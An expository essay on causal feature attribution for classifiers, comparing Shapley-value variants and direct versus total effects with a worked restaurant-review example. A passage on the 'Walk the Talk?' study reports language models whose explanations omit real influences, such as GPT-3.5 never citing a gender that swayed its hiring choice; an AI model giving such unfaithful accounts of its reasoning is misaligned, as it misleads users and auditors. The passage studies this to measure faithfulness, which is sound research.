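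The other is to move the interaction into the concept vectors. The layers that produce the service vector have access to the whole review, so they can make that vector worth 0.5 stars when the diner disliked the food and 1.5 when she liked it. The contributions then add up to exactly 4.5 stars, and the network keeps its accuracy. But the explanation lists 1.5 stars for service without showing that 1.0 of them depends on the food. The two penalties also don't determine which concept gets the extra star, since contributions of 0.5 for service and 2.5 for food would satisfy them equally well.

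The aircraft results fit the second possibility better. The penalties left the error almost unchanged (0.125 with them and 0.124 without), so the network did not have to give up anything important. Reducing each concept from 16 numbers to one raised the error from 0.123 to 0.412 in a version of the network whose layers for producing the concept vectors were four times as wide, so the vectors contain much more than whether a concept is present. Some of the extra information is legitimate detail about the manoeuvre. However, the 94.5% comes from comparisons in which one concept changes and the researchers measure the effect that passes through concepts whose labels stay the same. When a climb becomes a dive, for example, they measure how far the vector for "lead pursuit" (pointing the nose ahead of the other aircraft) moves the controls. A high share means that this spillover passes mainly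 through concepts that are present, not that the spillover is small.

The driving task can't settle the question, because only one concept is present at a time, so concepts can't interact. The results tables also report the shares of the effect but not the size of the remainder, IE_μ. Patching could test this more directly on a task like the review example. A researcher would copy the service vector from a review that praises both the waiter and the food into one that criticises both. If this added 1.5 stars, while rewriting the waiter passage added only 0.5, the interaction would be inside the service vector.

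## Dividing a prediction among concepts that cause one another

CCW-Net's penalties make the concepts' contributions add up, but they don't determine which concept gets the extra star that good service and good food earn together. Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players, can settle this by treating the concepts as players. The analyst starts from the average prediction, adds a review's concepts one at a time, and credits each with the change it makes. A concept's share is its average credit over all possible orders.

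For n concepts, the share of concept i is

φ_i = Σ_K [|K|! (n − |K| − 1)! / n!] × [v(K ∪ {i}) − v(K)].

Here K runs over the sets of concepts that do not contain i, and v(K) is the average prediction when the concepts in K have the values they have in this review. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the concepts in K come before i. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list four axioms that only these shares satisfy:

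- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.
- **Linearity:** the shares for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sums of the shares for each model.
- **Nullity:** a concept that never changes v gets nothing.
- **Symmetry:** two concepts that always change v by the same amount get equal shares.

None of the axioms determines v. To calculate v for service alone, the analyst has to decide whether food, which has not been added yet, keeps its usual distribution or changes with the service. This is again the choice between direct and total effects. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, calls the definition of v "often the most consequential modelling choice".

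### Two divisions of the same 1.375 stars

Consider a review by a diner who had good service and liked the food, with a predicted rating of 4.5 stars. If half of all diners are served well, the average prediction is 3.125 stars, so the explanation has to divide the difference of 1.375 stars between service and food.

Marginal Shapley values draw the absent concepts from their overall distribution, in which 65% of diners like the food. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, proposed a version in which the absent concepts respond to an intervention on the present ones:

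v(K) = E[f(X) | do(C_K = c_K)].

Setting service to good then raises the share of diners who like the food to 80%, but setting the food to good doesn't change the service.

| Concepts added so far | Marginal v | Causal v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.125 | 3.125 |
| Good service | 3.625 | 4.000 |
| Good food | 3.750 | 3.750 |
| Both | 4.500 | 4.500 |

In the marginal version, service adds 0.5 stars when it comes first and 0.75 when it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.625. Food adds 0.625 when first and 0.875 when second, so its share is 0.75. In the causal version, service adds 0.875 when first and 0.75 when second, for a share of 0.8125, and food adds 0.625 when first and 0.5 when second, for a share of 0.5625. Food is therefore the more important concept in the marginal version, but service is in the causal version.

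Heskes and colleagues also split each share into two parts. The direct part is the change in the prediction when a concept is set to its value in this review and the distribution of the absent concepts stays the same. The indirect part is the further change when that distribution then shifts in response. If service comes first, the direct part is 3.625 − 3.125 = 0.5 stars and the indirect part is 4.0 − 3.625 = 0.375 stars. If service comes second, no concept is absent, so all 0.75 stars are direct. Averaged over the two orders, service's share is 0.625 stars direct and 0.1875 stars indirect. Food's share is entirely direct, because food does not influence service.

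The 0.1875 stars are a quarter of the natural indirect effect of 0.75 stars. Half of the diners whose predictions are averaged already had good service, which halves the effect, and food comes first in half of the orderings of the concepts, which halves it again.

### A share is not a total effect

Heskes and colleagues are only partly right to say that their values explain the total effect of each feature. When service comes first, it adds 0.875 stars, half of its total effect of 1.75. When it comes second, it adds 0.75 stars, half of its controlled direct effect with good food, which is 1.5. Its share of 0.8125 is the average of these two amounts, so it corresponds to neither effect.

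The mixture can produce odd results. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), a model predicts diabetes from a patient's blood glucose and the carbohydrates eaten at breakfast before the test. Breakfast raises glucose but has no connection with diabetes. Causal Shapley values still give a large breakfast a negative share, as if it protected against diabetes, a result Martin and Haufe call false.

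Breakfast's share is the average of its effects in the two orders. When breakfast comes first, glucose responds to it, and a perfectly accurate model's average predicted risk stays at 15% whatever people ate, so the total effect is zero. When breakfast comes after glucose, a large breakfast lowers the predicted risk because it accounts for part of a high reading. The share is therefore negative. This is misleading as a total effect, but it correctly reflects that the model lowers its estimate for a patient with the same glucose and a larger breakfast.

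Martin and Haufe instead propose intervening on the other features but only observing the one under study. Breakfast then gets a share of zero. However, the shares no longer add up to the prediction, and the method is mainly meant to identify which features are informative about diabetes, not to explain how a particular model works.

### Putting causes first

Frye and colleagues had proposed including causal knowledge differently, by dropping the symmetry axiom and averaging only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. Only one order remains in the review example, so service gets 0.875 stars and food 0.5. They argue that when one feature completely determines another, an equal division hides which of the two is the cause.

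One test of this used a network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The causes-first orders put age, sex, race and native country before features such as marital status and education. Sex had a fairly small share when all orders counted, but the largest share, roughly 3% of the model's accuracy, when only causes-first orders counted.

Unlike both versions above, Frye and colleagues draw values for absent features from cases that match the features already added, which gives conditional Shapley values. In the review example, these average 0.73 stars for service and 0.65 for food over both orders. The story about attentive owners has the same data, so its conditional values are the same, even though service has no influence on food there. The causal Shapley values in that story are 0.625 for service and 0.75 for food, equal to the marginal ones.

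Correlations can even reverse the sign of a concept's share. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) explains a survival model's prediction for one person in an American health survey. Conditional values made the person's age look protective, although older people in the data died sooner. The person's magnesium level was typical of someone older, so adding the actual age after the magnesium level made the person seem younger than expected.

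Heskes and colleagues also object that, when the orders are restricted, a causal arrow that makes no difference to the data can change the explanation too much. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and all combinations of inputs are equally common. When the prediction is 1, each input gets a share of 1/4. If the analyst declares the first input a cause of the second, but with an influence of zero, the shares become 0 and 1/2.

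### Do a model's inputs cause one another?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version with an argument about what an algorithm's inputs are. They distinguish the features of a real object from the values that someone enters into the program. The season influences the temperature outdoors, but typing "winter" into one field of a form does not alter the number in the temperature field. An intervention on some inputs therefore leaves the others at their usual distribution:

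E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)].

The right-hand side is the marginal v. The only causal knowledge it requires is that the inputs cause the output, which is certain for any program.

They illustrate the alternative with a function that returns its first input and ignores the second. If the two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 half the time, conditional Shapley values give the ignored input a share of plus or minus 0.25. Causal Shapley values also give an unused concept a share whenever it influences a used one. Suppose a classifier ignores service and predicts 4 stars when the diner likes the food and 2 when she does not. Its average prediction is 3.3 stars. For the review of the good evening, the marginal share of service is zero, but the causal share is 0.15 stars, and putting causes first raises it to 0.3. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that the meaning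 of a zero share depends entirely on the choice of v.

Frye and colleagues accept the mathematics of Janzing and colleagues but say it concerns how inputs produce a prediction, whereas their own aim is to include the causal structure of the data. Heskes and colleagues go further and call the marginal version counterintuitive. They trained a model to predict bicycle rentals in Washington and compared two days in 2012 with temperatures of about 13 degrees, one in October and one in December. The model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. Marginal values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, based on temperature. But 13 degrees is warm for December, and psychological research suggests that people explain events by comparing them with what is normal. Causal values gave credit to both season and temperature, and differed between the days. Values calculated by putting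 causes first gave most of the credit to the season.

This argument is about people, and Heskes and colleagues concede that user studies still have to confirm it. The argument of Janzing and colleagues doesn't depend on user studies, but it only establishes which version describes the program. Reporting the direct and indirect parts separately would meet most of Janzing and colleagues' concern. For the classifier that ignores service, the direct part of the share is zero and all 0.15 stars are indirect. A reader could see from this split, but not from a single causal share, that the classifier does not use service itself.

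The names add to the confusion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the marginal version "interventional" because it intervenes on the inputs, while Heskes and colleagues reserve "causal" for interventions whose effects spread to other features. The taxonomy endorses an earlier recommendation that every paper state which version it computes.

### Concepts are not inputs

The classifier reads words and has no separate input for service. The concept of service can describe either the words or the dinner they are about. Whether the argument of Janzing and colleagues applies depends on which the analyst means.

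If "service" means what the review says about the waiter, changing it does not change what the review says about the food, just as changing one field of a form does not change another, and the marginal shares of 0.625 and 0.75 are appropriate. If "service" means what happened at the table, it is one of the real features that Janzing and colleagues distinguish from the inputs, and their argument gives no reason to hold the diner's opinion of the food fixed. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) takes this second view of images, arguing that an intervention on one factor behind a picture should also change the factors that depend on it.

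Even on the first reading, part of the argument fails for concepts. Anyone can compute v for a table of inputs by running the program, but v for concepts depends on the texts that express a given combination, and therefore on how diners write. Easy-going diners who write warmly can distort the shares, just as they can distort an estimate of the controlled direct effect.

Researchers have dealt with the gap between inputs and concepts in several ways. *Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models* (2022) generates a changed photograph and divides the difference in predicted attractiveness among attributes such as baldness and makeup. *Latent SHAP* (2022) needs only a map from inputs to concepts, not a map from concepts back to inputs. It therefore avoids generating texts or images, but has to rely on statistical relationships in existing data.

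*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced ConceptSHAP. According to Toker and colleagues, it gives each concept a share of the credit for the model's predictive performance across a dataset. These shares therefore do not explain any single prediction, and a concept can have a high share without raising or lowering the rating on average.

### Giving credit to arrows

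Wang and colleagues object that any method that credits concepts has to divide the credit between causes and effects. Putting causes first ignores food's direct effect, while causal Shapley values reduce a concept's share merely because the graph includes a concept downstream of it. Their method, Shapley Flow, credits the graph's arrows instead.

The algorithm compares a case with a background case. At first, every arrow transmits the background value of the concept at its start. The algorithm then follows the paths from the source to the prediction one by one, updating each arrow on the way. Whenever the prediction changes, the algorithm credits each arrow on the path it just completed with the whole change. Each arrow's final credit is its average over different orders of the arrows that leave each concept.

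A diner likes the food exactly when the service is good. Her review of a good evening gets 4.5 stars, and her review of a bad one gets 1.5. If the direct arrow comes first, it adds 0.5 stars and the path through food adds 2.5. If the path through food comes first, it and the direct arrow each add 1.5. Averaged over the two orders, the direct arrow gets 1.0 star and each of the two arrows on the path through food gets 2.0.

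The three credits add up to 5.0 stars, although the prediction rose by only 3.0, because the path through food has two arrows and its 2.0 stars are counted twice. Adding only the credits on arrows that cross a single line between the source and the prediction gives the correct total. A line next to the prediction crosses the direct arrow and the one from food, which gives 1.0 star to service and 2.0 to food, as if the two were separate inputs. A line next to service gives it all 3.0 stars, as putting causes first would. Wang and colleagues use such lines to interpret the dispute about inputs as a disagreement over where to draw the boundary of "the model".

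Shapley Flow also requires an arrow to get the same credit wherever the line runs, which excludes some orders. In the earlier example with ambiance, the four paths can change in 24 orders, but Shapley Flow uses only the 12 in which the two paths through ambiance change one right after the other.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise Shapley Flow in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. Each concept's share is the sum of the credit on its outgoing arrows, and they object that these shares do not add up to the change in the prediction. They also say that Shapley Flow gives no credit to what a concept contributes independently of its causes. The second criticism is less convincing, because Wang and colleagues gave each feature in their health example a separate background term, which can receive credit.

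Sun and colleagues' method, DAG-SHAP, averages over orders of arrows in which the arrows into a concept come before those out of it. Applied to the review of the good evening, it gives 0.63 stars to the arrow from service to the rating, 0.275 to the arrow from service to food and 0.47 to the arrow from food to the rating. Service gets the first two, 0.91 stars in total, and food gets 0.47. In their own example, causal Shapley values give 3/4 to a cause and 5/4 to its effect, while DAG-SHAP gives 3/2 and 1/2. Putting the cause first would also give 3/2 and 1/2, so the example supports giving more credit to causes but not the added complexity of averaging over orders of arrows.

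### What the analyst has to know

Recent work has made these methods easier to compute. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) develops faster algorithms for the version that puts causes first, and *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies that version to large numbers of genetic features. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for a close relative of causal Shapley values that divides the real outcome instead of a model's prediction. If fixing one variable blocks every path from a second variable to the outcome, also fixing the second doesn't change the outcome, so a program can skip that calculation.

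This reduction largely disappears for a classifier that reads text. A review can mention every concept, so each has its own arrow to the text and none can block another. Eight concepts then require all 256 combinations. Witter and colleagues also show that if the data determine the effect of intervening on each variable alone, they determine the effect of every joint intervention, so checking the eight concepts one at a time is enough.

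*CAS* (2026), the Causal Attribution Score, also leaves out the links between concepts, despite its name. It sets every absent concept to a baseline level. If the baseline is poor service and poor food, service gets 1.0 star and food gets 2.0, or a third and two thirds of the total, whether or not service influences food.

Methods that do include the links need someone to supply them. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, asks the user for a partial causal order and for a statement about which groups of features have a hidden common cause. The shares for the same review, computed from the same data with the same classifier, depend on the answer:

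| What the user declares | Service | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Service influences food | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Food influences service | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| A hidden cause influences both | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Each influences the other | 0.73 | 0.65 |

*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the graph from the data instead. This cannot work with only service and food, because all four descriptions fit the data equally well. Other concepts may help determine the direction of an arrow, but a hidden cause, such as an attentive owner, can still lead the algorithm to a wrong graph. In this example, the choice between the first two rows changes the share of service by 0.27 stars, more than the 0.19-star difference between the causal and marginal versions.

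## Should an explanation report the direct or the total effect?

Suppose a language model rejects a job applicant and explains that she has too little education, without mentioning her gender. Suppose also that it judges applicants exactly as the equations of the LIBERTy benchmark do, in which gender affects an applicant's quality only through mediators such as education. If researchers change only the gender in her application, the decision stays the same, so the explanation seems complete. But Toker and colleagues, who built the benchmark, let her education change as a result. By their standard, gender has an effect, and an explanation that gives it no weight is wrong.

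The benchmark's paper states that faithfulness is always relative to the model being explained, so its invented labour market doesn't have to resemble the real one. This is a good defence of invented data, but it fits poorly with total effects. If gender no longer influenced education in the benchmark's equations, the total effect of gender would change for any language model that responds to education, even though the model stayed the same.

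### Naming what influenced the answer

Matton and colleagues, in *Walk the Talk?*, test whether language models' explanations of their own answers match what influenced those answers. They first write down the total effect of a concept on the answer to one question, but then replace it with a direct effect. Their reasoning rests on three premises:

1. An explanation should name the concepts that influenced the answer.
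2. It can leave out a concept that influenced the answer only by changing other concepts.
3. Researchers can find the concepts that belong in the explanation by changing one at a time and keeping the rest of the question the same.

Let C_m be the concept under study, C_i the other concepts in the question, and V everything else about it, such as its style and syntax. The direct effect on the answer Y of changing C_m from c to c′ is

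E[Y | do(C_m = c′, all C_i = c_i, V = v)] − E[Y | do(C_m = c, all C_i = c_i, V = v)].

This is a controlled direct effect, with the other concepts held at the values they have in this question. Those are the values they would have without the change, so for a single question the controlled direct effect equals the natural direct effect.

Because the answers are choices from a list and can't be subtracted, Matton and colleagues measure a concept's effect by how far the answer probabilities move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the concept's alternative values. They also measure how often the model's explanations cite the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between these two measures across all its concepts, so a score of 1 means that the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects.

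Their opening example concerns two applicants for a nursing job. Candidate A is a 54-year-old man, intelligent and compassionate, and candidate B is a 26-year-old woman who enjoys helping people and solves problems well. GPT-3.5 preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred candidate A, now the woman, in 70%, so candidate B's share fell from 74% to 30%. In its explanations, GPT-3.5 attributed its choice to skills and traits in about five trials out of six, to age in about two thirds, and to gender in none. The researchers wrote the question to provoke this behaviour, so the example shows that such omissions occur but doesn't measure how common they are.

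On 30 questions designed to elicit social stereotypes, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The ranking of the models is uncertain, since the 90% interval for GPT-4o on the first set runs from 0.24 to 0.86. The individual questions are more informative. One describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asks who is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that they couldn't tell, and the two GPT models attributed this to the question's ambiguity. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered their safety training, which they left out of their explanations.

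### Objections to the three premises

A good explanation can leave out weak influences, such as a time of day that moved a probability by half a percent. The correlation allows for this, because omitting a weak influence lowers it only slightly. But if gender influenced a hiring decision, the explanation should include it, because a reader would want to know.

An explanation that leaves out indirect influences is open to the objection from the start of this section. A reader who learns only that education decided the outcome doesn't learn that gender had shaped the applicant's education. Matton and colleagues could reply that this happened in the applicant's life, before the model read anything, much as Janzing and colleagues argue that a program's inputs do not cause one another. Matton and colleagues also leave out indirect influences when judging explanations. If a model says it advised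 a pregnant patient to stop taking lithium because of her pregnancy, the judge must not count this as saying that her sex influenced the advice.

The rule becomes dangerous if we extend it to influences inside the model. Gender may have influenced GPT-3.5 by changing how it rated the candidates' skills. Its explanations named the skills, so they would be faithful under the extended rule. The measurement avoids this problem because we keep the description of the skills fixed and count any remaining effect of gender as direct. That is the better rule for an audit, so the second premise should cover only influences between concepts in the world.

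Changing one concept at a time requires the concepts to be separable, but those that GPT-4o listed for the study sometimes weren't. For a patient with a heart attack, it listed "reason for the visit" and "symptoms" as two concepts with identical contents: chest pain, sweating and nausea. Removing one while keeping the other changes nothing, so both concepts have a direct effect of zero, even if the answer depends entirely on the chest pain. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts together, but someone must first notice that they overlap.

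Overlap is harder to notice when different facts support the same conclusion. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of language models for clinical decisions, found that only 19.2% of 156 symptom concepts drove the answer, compared with 31.8% of 170 anatomical ones. A symptom can fail such a test even if the model used it. If a patient has a fever, a cough and aching muscles, deleting the cough may still leave enough evidence for influenza. The low percentages are a reason to distrust the explanations, but they don't show that the models didn't use about four in five of the symptoms.

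### Newer models and methods

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, applied the same kind of score to newer models. On 100 questions about social stereotypes, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.78, Qwen3.5-27B 0.73 and Gemma-4-12B 0.62. These scores can't safely be compared with those of the older models, because Luo, Nahian and colleagues used a different measure of distance and reworded the questions.

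They also propose a remedy that changes the answer instead of the explanation. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, finds those that the explanation doesn't credit, and deletes them. The first model then answers the shortened question without seeing the original. This raised the scores of Gemma-4-12B to 0.82 and Qwen3.5-27B to 0.80, but hardly changed the score of Qwen3.5-9B, which credited different concepts each time it answered. The uncertainty intervals overlap in all three cases. The gain was much clearer on factual questions to which the researchers had added a hint at a randomly chosen answer, where scores rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma.

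Deleting a concept removes only its direct effect. If gender is deleted from an application, an explanation may credit education and not gender, but any effect gender had on the applicant's education remains. Luo and colleagues concede that they treat concepts as independent, and suggest that a causal graph could help decide what to delete.

Some developers now train models to the same standard. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a factor into a prompt and rewards the model for mentioning it if and only if the insertion changed the decision. Because the rest of the prompt stays fixed, the reward depends on the factor's direct effect. A model that learned to do this perfectly would still not report influences that run through other concepts.

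### When the diners change and the classifier does not

Another argument for direct effects is that an explanation of a classifier should remain true as long as the classifier stays the same. Total effects don't meet this requirement. Suppose the restaurants in the review example set up a tasting counter by the door, where diners judge the food before they meet a waiter. Now 65% of diners like the food whatever service they get. The classifier and its average predictions for each combination of service and food haven't changed.

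| Effect of service | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.75 stars | 1.15 stars |
| Natural direct | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Natural indirect | 0.75 | 0 |
| Controlled direct, food poor | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Controlled direct, food good | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The natural direct effect rises because it depends on the share of diners who would like the food after poor service, which rose from 50% to 65%. "Report the direct effect" is therefore too vague a conclusion. Only the controlled direct effects, and averages of them with weights fixed in advance, stay the same.

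The starting point can be disputed, because someone who asks why well-served diners get such high predicted ratings on a particular website is asking about the diners as well as the classifier, and the answer should change when the diners do. That is a fair question, but the explanation goes out of date whenever the diners or the classifier changes, so a company that sells the classifier to many websites could not print it in the manual.

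Even the controlled direct effects in the table can change. They don't depend on how concepts influence one another, but they can depend on how people express the concepts, because they are averages over the reviews that people write. Suppose that after a dinner with good service and good food, half of all diners write detailed reviews that get 5.0 stars and half write short ones that get 4.0, for an average of 4.5. If people start writing on their phones and 80% of these reviews are now short, the average falls to 4.2 stars. The controlled direct effect with good food then drops from 1.5 to 1.2 stars, provided that the other averages don't change.

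### When the list of concepts grows

Bjøru and colleagues defend total effects by arguing that a concept's influence should not depend on which other concepts the analyst lists. In their view, if the analyst adds concepts to the list while the classifier and the world stay the same, the direct effect can change but the total effect does not.

Their example is a classifier that judges age from photographs. If "young" is the only concept on the list, its whole effect is direct. If the analyst adds grey hair and glasses, part of the effect becomes indirect. If the list includes every physical feature through which age can show in a photograph, the direct effect is zero. The same happens with reviews, assuming that service affects the text only through what diners write about the waiter and the food:

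| Concepts on the list | Natural direct effect of service | Total effect of service |
|---|---|---|
| Service | 1.75 stars | 1.75 stars |
| Service, food | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| Service, food, the diner's remarks about the waiter | 0 | 1.75 |

The choice between the two effects mattered for the celebrity photographs. Adding makeup was more likely to flip a "not attractive" prediction when other concepts, such as a pointy nose, could change in response (0.410) than when they were held fixed (0.353). Giving a pointy nose to young women without one would by itself flip 35% of their "not attractive" predictions.

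For the photograph of one young woman, the probability that making her old would change the age classification was 0.121 for the total effect and zero for the direct effect. In the generated pictures, the classifier's output was still "young" when only her face had aged, but it was "old" when she also had grey hair or glasses. Someone who saw only the direct effect might conclude that age made no difference to her classification.

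A direct effect's dependence on the list of mediators is not necessarily a fault. When the analyst adds food, the direct effect falls from 1.75 stars to 1.00, so 0.75 stars of the effect pass through food. The total effect can't reveal this because it stays constant. A direct effect is misleading only if the analyst doesn't say which mediators it leaves out. Bjøru and colleagues could answer that readers tend to remember the number without the list.

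A stronger reply is that some direct effects don't depend on the list in this way. Matton and colleagues keep everything else in the question fixed, including anything not on the list. If an editor rewrites only the remarks about the waiter, the food passage stays the same whether or not "food" is listed, and the average effect for badly served diners is 1.0 star either way. This works for texts that state each concept in its own words, such as "a 54-year-old man", but not for photographs, where no separate part of the image shows age. So the argument from the list is much stronger for images than for text.

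The list also determines how much of the text counts as one concept. GPT-4o found an average of 4.5 concepts in each question about stereotypes and 10.5 in each medical question. Cutting a patient's history into smaller pieces can leave each piece with little effect of its own, which may partly explain why the medical scores were lower.

*Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) supports total effects with an argument about credit. If a website hosts a video and an unauthorised copy of it, the credit belongs to the creator of the original. Credit for an accurate weather forecast likewise belongs to the weather model, not to the presenter who reads it out on television. Most people would agree with these judgements, which are about who did the work. Finding a weakness in a program is a different task, and it requires the direct effect. For example, a program that uses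 only the presenter's words will make a wrong prediction if she misreads the forecast, however good the weather model was, and we need the direct effect of her words to find this weakness.

### Does the total effect really stay the same?

Adding a mediator to a correct causal model leaves the total effect unchanged, but adding a common cause can change the estimate. In the story about attentive owners, it lowers the estimated effect of service from 1.75 stars to 1.15. Bjøru and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the concepts on their list are independent of everything else in the photograph. That assumption is strong, because they chose their concepts from 40 labelled attributes and left out the rest.

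A longer list also needs more arrows, and any of them can be wrong. If an analyst assumes that food influences service rather than the reverse, the estimated total effect of service will be 1.15 stars instead of 1.75. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge making such choices. They treated age and gender as independent, although the two are correlated in the celebrity photographs, because they considered the correlation an accident of how the photographs were collected. But they kept an arrow from gender to smiling, as shorthand for social expectations. If that correlation was also an accident of the collection, the arrow should be removed, along with every effect of gender through smiling. This could matter, because a smile would have flipped 24% of the "not attractive" predictions for unsmiling young women and 18% of those for unsmiling young men.

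A short concept list leaves some changes to the image unspecified. If "young" is the only concept, for example, the list doesn't specify whether an older face should have grey hair. Bjøru and colleagues expect that an image generator trained this way might learn to add it. If it does, but not as often as ageing would, the result will be neither the total effect nor the direct effect with hair colour held fixed.

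Even a correct graph doesn't determine the equations. This hardly matters for the woman's photograph, because every set of equations that fits the data gives a probability between 0.121 and 0.138. But Bjøru and colleagues warn that for rare cases the range can extend from 0 to 1. Two models that fit the data equally well can then give opposite explanations, each with complete certainty. The range in the review example, 2.0 to 3.0 stars for a badly served diner who disliked the food, is between these two extremes.

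The argument about changing conditions also applies to the photographs. Under the fitted equations, the woman would have only about a 7% chance of having grey hair if she were old, because few celebrities in the dataset are grey. If half of all women went grey with age, the probability of flipping her prediction would be at least 0.5 instead of 0.121, with the same photograph and the same classifier. Bjøru and colleagues suggest rebalancing the equations when explanations should match common expectations about grey hair.

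The total effect is the same however many mediators the analyst lists, but it depends on how the concepts influence one another in the world. The controlled direct effect depends instead on which concepts the analyst holds fixed. Neither kind of stability is more important in general.

### What do readers take an explanation to mean?

Bjøru and colleagues also argue that total effects are easier to understand, because people naturally explain things by their causes and because a reader needs to know less about the details of the causal model. But thinking in terms of causes doesn't settle whether someone has the direct or the total effect in mind. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) adopts the philosopher James Woodward's view that an explanation shows what would have been different under other conditions. On that view we might ask "What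 if the waiter had been polite?", but the answer depends on whether the diner's opinion of the food can improve.

The same paper cites survey research in which a chief scientist called causal factors "the holy grail of explainability", and many organisations expressed similar feelings. This shows a demand for causal explanations, but not whether the people who want them would interpret a reported number as the direct or the total effect.

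An experiment could test whether people confuse direct and total effects. Researchers would tell participants that good service is worth 1.75 stars and ask them to predict how two changes would affect the star rating. In the first, someone rewrites badly served diners' complaints about the waiter as praise. In the second, badly run restaurants retrain their waiters. The correct answers are 1.0 star for the first and 1.75 for the second, so participants who answered 1.75 to both would have mistaken a total effect for a direct one. A second group, told that good service is worth 1.0 star, would show whether people also mistake a direct effect for a total one.

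### Matching the effect to the purpose

The dispute is easier to resolve once somebody says what the explanation is for.

| Purpose | Effect to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing what a model uses | Controlled direct effects at several levels | Service adds 0.5 stars with poor food and 1.5 with good food |
| Checking a model's explanation of its own answer | Direct effect with the rest of the question fixed | Swapping genders moves candidate B from 74% to 30% |
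| Foreseeing the result of a real change | Total effect under the conditions that will then apply | Better service adds 1.75 stars, or 1.15 with a tasting counter |
| Advising a rejected applicant | Total effect of an action that she can still take | A further year of study adds 4 points |
| Judging discrimination | Effects along the paths considered unfair | A woman loses 3, 7 or 8 points |

An auditor who relies on a total effect can end up looking for a direct effect that doesn't exist. One classifier from the discussion of Shapley values ignores service and gives 4 stars if the diner likes the food and 2 if she does not. Service still has a total effect of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 stars on its predictions, because it affects whether the diner likes the food. A developer who tried to make this classifier less sensitive to remarks about waiters would find nothing to correct.

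A restaurant owner would make the opposite error. An owner who plans to retrain the waiters and reads that better service adds only half a star to reviews with poor food will underestimate the benefit, because better service would have led some of those reviewers to enjoy their food more. The owner needs the total effect for the restaurant as it will be after the retraining.

Whether advice to a rejected applicant should use the direct or the total effect depends on when she would act. The hiring classifier from the discussion of path-specific effects gives 4 points for each year of education and 2 for each year of work experience. Suppose an applicant misses the threshold by 3 points. If she had studied for another year before applying, she would have worked for a year less, so her score would have been 4 − 2 = 2 points higher (the total effect) and she would still have failed. If she goes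 back to university for a year now, she keeps her work experience, so her score rises by 4 points (the direct effect) and she passes.

Both figures are total effects, but one depends on a past that she can't change. Bjøru and colleagues note that, in general, such advice concerns only the future results of real actions, and only concepts that the person can change. The direct effect here is also 4 points, but a direct effect can miss other benefits of an action. If the course included half a year of work experience, her score would rise by 5 points, but the direct effect would still be 4.

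Choosing between the direct and the total effect is least adequate when the purpose is to assess discrimination. As the discussion of path-specific effects showed, whether a woman's loss counts as 3, 7 or 8 points depends on which paths one considers unfair. Reporting only the direct effect would assume an answer to that moral question without stating it.

### What a report has to state

In the review example, "service" has many different effects on the same classifier. A reader can interpret any of them only if the analyst states the contrast, the mediators and their levels, the population, and the causal graph.

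The measured effect depends on the contrast, which is the pair of values that the analyst compares. In one question from Matton and colleagues, a man and a woman are at a party, and the model has to say who was acting calmly and reasonably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the man, who was talking softly, in 26% of trials. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose the softly speaking person, now a woman, in 5% of trials, a fall of 21 percentage points. When they removed the genders, it chose that person in 84%, a rise of 58 points from the original. The swap shows a bias in favour of men, and the removal shows that mentioning gender makes the model reluctant to choose anyone. An average of the two divergences would show neither, because a divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction.

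Feature importance charts often don't state whether the analyst held the mediators fixed or let them respond, although the choice of method may already have determined this. Heskes and colleagues point out that marginal Shapley values capture only direct effects, so a chart of them cannot show what a concept does by changing other concepts. If the analyst held a mediator fixed, the report also has to give the level, because the effect of service is three times as large when the food is good as when it is poor.

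Every average effect depends on the population, including standardized direct effects, and total effects depend on it even more, as the small number of grey-haired celebrities shows. Finally, the report should include the graph and identify the missing arrows as well as those the analyst drew. The difference between 1.75 stars and 1.15 depends on the graph having an arrow from service to food and no common cause of the two, such as an attentive owner.

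All of this fits into a short paragraph. For the review example, it could read as follows:

Changing the service from poor to good raises the predicted rating by 0.5 stars if the diner's opinion of the food remains poor, and by 1.5 stars if it remains good. If the service can also change diners' opinions of the food, the average increase is 1.75 stars when 50% of diners like the food after poor service and 80% like it after good service. This calculation assumes that service influences opinions of the food, that these opinions do not influence the service, and that nothing else influences both.

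A reader who suspects that attentive owners cause both the good service and the good food would have to reject the 1.75 stars, but could still use the 0.5 and the 1.5.
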